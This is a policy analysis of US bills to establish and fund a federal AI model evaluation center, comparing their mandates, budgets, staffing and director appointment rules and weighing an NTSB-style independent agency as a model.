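H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. That is twice what Congress has appropriated for the evaluator. If Congress then appropriated the money, it would pay for 44 people at IFP's estimated cost per employee.

Those in charge of the bill seem to think $20 million is too little. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Babin went further in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, saying funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". But he also asked members to authorize the center in a way that would not endanger the bill later.

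The danger was probably a House procedural rule. According to Transformer, the rule prevents a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. Transformer's two sources said the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone introduced them. But the committee's own record lists the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn, and Roll Call describes Obernolte speaking for it. The sources may have meant other amendments or misremembered the order of events. Either way, the ceiling explains why a sponsor with the chairman's support gave up an increase in his own bill.

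Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have let the center hire as many experts as it needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew one on appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans", which presumably concerned the evaluator's award from the Technology Modernization Fund.

The ceiling restricts what the Science Committee can recommend, but an authorization provides no money. The appropriators would remain free to provide more or less. The administration has requested $27 million for the center in 2027, so the bill's supporters would be authorizing less than the President asked for. Anyone who opposed the increase could cite the lower figure.

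### Rival designs

The Senate's older counterpart is S. 3952, which Todd Young introduced in February with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) reuses much of the text that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in 2024 but renames the institute the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation". NIST's director would have 90 days to establish the center. The section on the center authorizes no money and does not require a separate director.

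That section lists 17 functions. Some concern security, such as examining safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Others have little to do with testing advanced models, such as listing occupations that need training for AI and studying how the government could use AI to fight fraud. An office of about 30 people could spend years on this list without testing any unreleased models. The bill assigns a voluntary program for testing them to NIST's under secretary and the Energy Secretary, and that program would end after seven years.

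S. 3952 also keeps the 2024 bill's strict limits on the release of companies' confidential material. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, led the opposition to the 2024 version.

H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, is broader and harder to pass. It begins with a section on the center, but the House referred it to many committees, including Judiciary and Ways and Means, and any of them can delay it.

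The Great American AI Act would have changed the evaluator more than either. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft of nearly 270 pages on June 4, two days after Trump's executive order on advanced models. The draft would establish the center within Commerce and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the center's director, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office.

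The draft would take the center out of NIST and have it license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that audit AI developers. Large developers would need a licensed auditor but, according to Transformer, would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The center would therefore gain authority over auditors but very little over the developers themselves.

The draft failed because of a different provision, which would have blocked states from regulating the development of advanced models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but thought its limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good. The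 sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately. H.R. 9363 covers the part on the center, but leaves out the move and provides a fifth of the money.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's rules for companies into the FRONTIER Act. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the Secretary would appoint this official. The Under Secretary would write the rules, receive companies' reports of safety incidents, and license the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

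The July bill never mentions the center. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary's post. The bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special hiring power and very little ability to charge fees. Yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of regulations, and the Secretary would consult the under secretary before ordering a company to suspend a model. The writer notes that Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, had recently left, and doubts that a new office would work better than a neglected old one. A new office could also worsen the neglect, since it would compete with the center, in the same department, for the few people who can test advanced models.

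Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals for regulating advanced AI, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The other two are the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Targeted News Service carried Representative Don Beyer's announcement of the SAFE AI Act's draft text on December 2 and reported that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

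MONITOR would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organizations for testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does.

SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous. The center could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and mandatory incident reporting. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican sponsor.

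SAFE is the only one of these proposals that would clearly end the evaluator's reliance on companies' goodwill. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year the Secretary could stop releases without the testing system meant to inform those decisions.

The White House is acting without waiting for any of these bills. Its Super Intelligence Force has given developers of advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

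The proposals compare as follows under the five means of control. Dashes mark points on which little is known so far.

| | Mandate | Money | Staff | Director | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Must test advanced models; companies take part voluntarily | $20 million a year authorized, 2027–2032 | Up to 15 experts outside normal rules | Secretary appoints; no term | Test results optional; company material needs consent |
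| S. 3952 | 17 functions, mostly guidelines and methods | None in the section on the center | Wider power to hire experts | No separate director required | Company material only combined and anonymous |
| Great American AI Act | Voluntary standards, tests, licensing of auditors | $100 million a year authorized, 2027–2029 | Experts paid above the ordinary scale | Secretary appoints | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Rules and licensing, by a new office | None | No special hiring power | Secretary appoints an under secretary | Companies publish reports; under secretary gets unredacted copies |
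| MONITOR Act | Approval before release; outside auditors test | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Binding standards; government tests | — | Evaluators placed inside companies | Secretary can block models | — |

The proposals differ most in mandate and money. Those that specify how the office's leader is chosen leave the choice to the Commerce Secretary, and none of the proposals is known to give the leader a fixed term. Hashim and colleagues note that FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would all put the new regulator in Commerce. This matters more as the office's powers grow, because an official who can suppress a warning from an advisory office can also suppress the finding that would legally justify blocking a model.

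### Would the House bill have prevented what happened?

Transformer argues that putting the center into law would "help insulate it from political influence" and keep a hostile administration from easily eliminating it. The second claim is right, because if H.R. 9363 had become law at the end of 2024, the Commerce Secretary could not have closed the evaluator, and neither the Secretary nor the President could have formally renamed it. The events of 2025 and 2026 give much less support to the claim about political influence.

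In February 2025, NIST was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 people. Had the bill been law then, it would have required the department to keep a center but set no minimum staff, so a center with three employees would have complied. The bill gives probationary employees no extra protection, and its special hiring power overrides the rules on appointment and pay but does not cover dismissal. The center's director would still have had a duty to test advanced models, but it is hard to see who could have sued the department for making that impossible. The Secretary would have had to mention the staffing gaps in an annual report, but only months after causing them.

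The evaluator's staff apparently kept their jobs in March 2025, although no statute protected them. The decision to spare technical staff protected them more than H.R. 9363 would have.

The bill would not have made it harder to remove Collin Burns in April 2026. Under a long-standing rule of American law, the power to appoint an official includes the power to dismiss them unless Congress provides otherwise, and this bill doesn't. Its clause on experience would have allowed Commerce to appoint Burns, who had worked at two leading AI companies, but would not have stopped the department from replacing him after four days. The bill would not have prevented the later vacancy either, because its three-month deadline covers only the first director.

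The June halt to the center's reports is a closer case. The bill lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, so National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who reportedly helped to impose the halt, would have been overriding a choice that Congress had assigned to someone else. Chris Fall, the center's director at the time, would have had a legal argument for refusing. But the Secretary could have dismissed him for using it, and Fall had his job only because Commerce had just removed Burns. Fall could also have complied without breaking the law, because publication is optional. The bill might have made the halt more awkward to order, but it probably would not have prevented it.

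The bill would also not have stopped the plan to move three senior officials to the White House. It fixes the center's place in NIST, so the administration could not have moved the whole office. But federal law generally lets departments lend employees to White House offices, and the bill does not forbid lending the center's staff. The bill would also have made part of the new arrangement official by requiring the director to consult Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP and one of the two officials to whom the center's staff would report.

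That direct line could have helped in June, when officials decided to restrict Fable 5. The center had tested the model but apparently had little say in the decision. The bill would have given the center's director a place in interagency discussions of AI policy convened by the President's staff, but it is unclear whether a 90-minute ultimatum from Commerce would count as such a discussion.

In each of the four cases, officials used a power over staff, the director or publications, and H.R. 9363 would not change any of those powers. The bill could still help indirectly. Officials may hesitate to weaken an office that Congress has just established with support from both parties, and good researchers may be more willing to join one with a secure future. The effect on recruitment is probably the stronger argument, since the center has lost several leaders this year.

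### The transportation board that Congress moved out

Congress has dealt with a similar problem before, with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transportation accidents. When Congress created the Transportation Department in 1966, it put the board inside the department. The law required the board to reach its conclusions independently of the Secretary, but the board relied on the department for money and administrative support. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the board out of the department, effective April 1975.

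Congress stated its reasons in the law. An accident investigator has to examine the rules and inspections of agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Transportation Department, and may have to conclude that they failed. Congress found that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government.

The board's protections now cover most of the means of control:

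- The five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. At least three must have technical qualifications. The President may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- When the board sends its budget request to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. No other agency may insist on reviewing the request or the board's testimony first.
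- The board must publish its accident reports.
- The Secretary of Transportation must answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days.

The White House and Congress still have a great deal of control over the board. The President nominates all five members and chooses the chair, subject to Senate confirmation. The White House budget office decides how much the President's budget requests for the board, and Congress decides each year how much it gets. The limits on removal did not prevent Trump from dismissing the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended.

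The NTSB needed independence because it might have to criticize its own department. Since June 2026, the evaluator's position has become more similar. Until this year, it judged companies' models, while Commerce only wanted those companies to do well. Commerce has since restricted two models and then approved their return, so an honest test result could show that the Secretary was wrong.

The board can issue subpoenas and has a legal right to inspect wreckage. The evaluator depends on companies' consent to get evidence, and leaving Commerce would not change that.

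The evaluator's work is also easier to hide than the board's. Plane crashes are public, so people expect a report. Outsiders usually don't know that the evaluator has tested a model, so they don't notice if no report appears. A duty to publish would therefore matter even more for the evaluator than for the board.

### What separation would cost

As a separate agency, the evaluator would lose easy access to NIST's specialists. It works with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and its published guidance on the statistics of model tests resembles work NIST has done for decades. The new agency could still pay NIST for help, but NIST would put its other work first. Section 22A gives NIST the power to run testbeds and sign research agreements, so Congress would have to grant the new agency similar powers.

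Small agencies also spend a larger share of their budgets on administration. A separate evaluator would need its own lawyers, budget officers, personnel staff and computer security. If that took eight people, they would equal between a quarter and a third of the center's present staff. With a budget of $100 million a year, they would be a minor expense. Separation therefore makes more sense for the office Obernolte wants than for the existing one.

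Losing influence is a smaller worry than the cost, because the evaluator had little influence inside Commerce to begin with, as the decision about Fable 5 showed.

Outside the department, the evaluator might learn of such decisions even later. The NTSB can work at some distance because it investigates after an accident, often for a year or more, and the Secretary of Transportation must then reply. A model test is most useful in the days before a release. A separate evaluator would therefore need a right to take part in those decisions, like the right in H.R. 9363, and officials would need a duty to respond to its findings.

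Companies might also cooperate less with an independent agency that had subpoena powers. They have supported the current evaluator partly because it sits in a technical agency that cannot regulate them. Under a law like SAFE, their willingness would matter less, since they would have to admit government testers.

Some members of Congress have considered putting the center in the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer, because Commerce's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety. Energy has the best case because it has national security laboratories and supercomputers. The War Department would have its own conflict because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Great American AI Act would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. The center might then no longer have to compete with NIST's laboratories for money, and the move would remove the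 layer of scientific management between the center and the Secretary.

Congress could copy several of the NTSB's protections without moving the evaluator out of Commerce. The Census Bureau, also part of Commerce, offers a model. Its director must have relevant experience and serves a five-year term, and the President can remove the director only after giving Congress written reasons 60 days in advance. A similar rule for the evaluator would have made it unlawful to remove Burns in four days, though it would not have prevented his eventual removal. Congress could also require the center to publish its test results by a deadline, leaving out dangerous details, and to send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time. These changes would fit into H.R. 9363 and cost almost nothing, so the House's $20 million ceiling would not prevent them.
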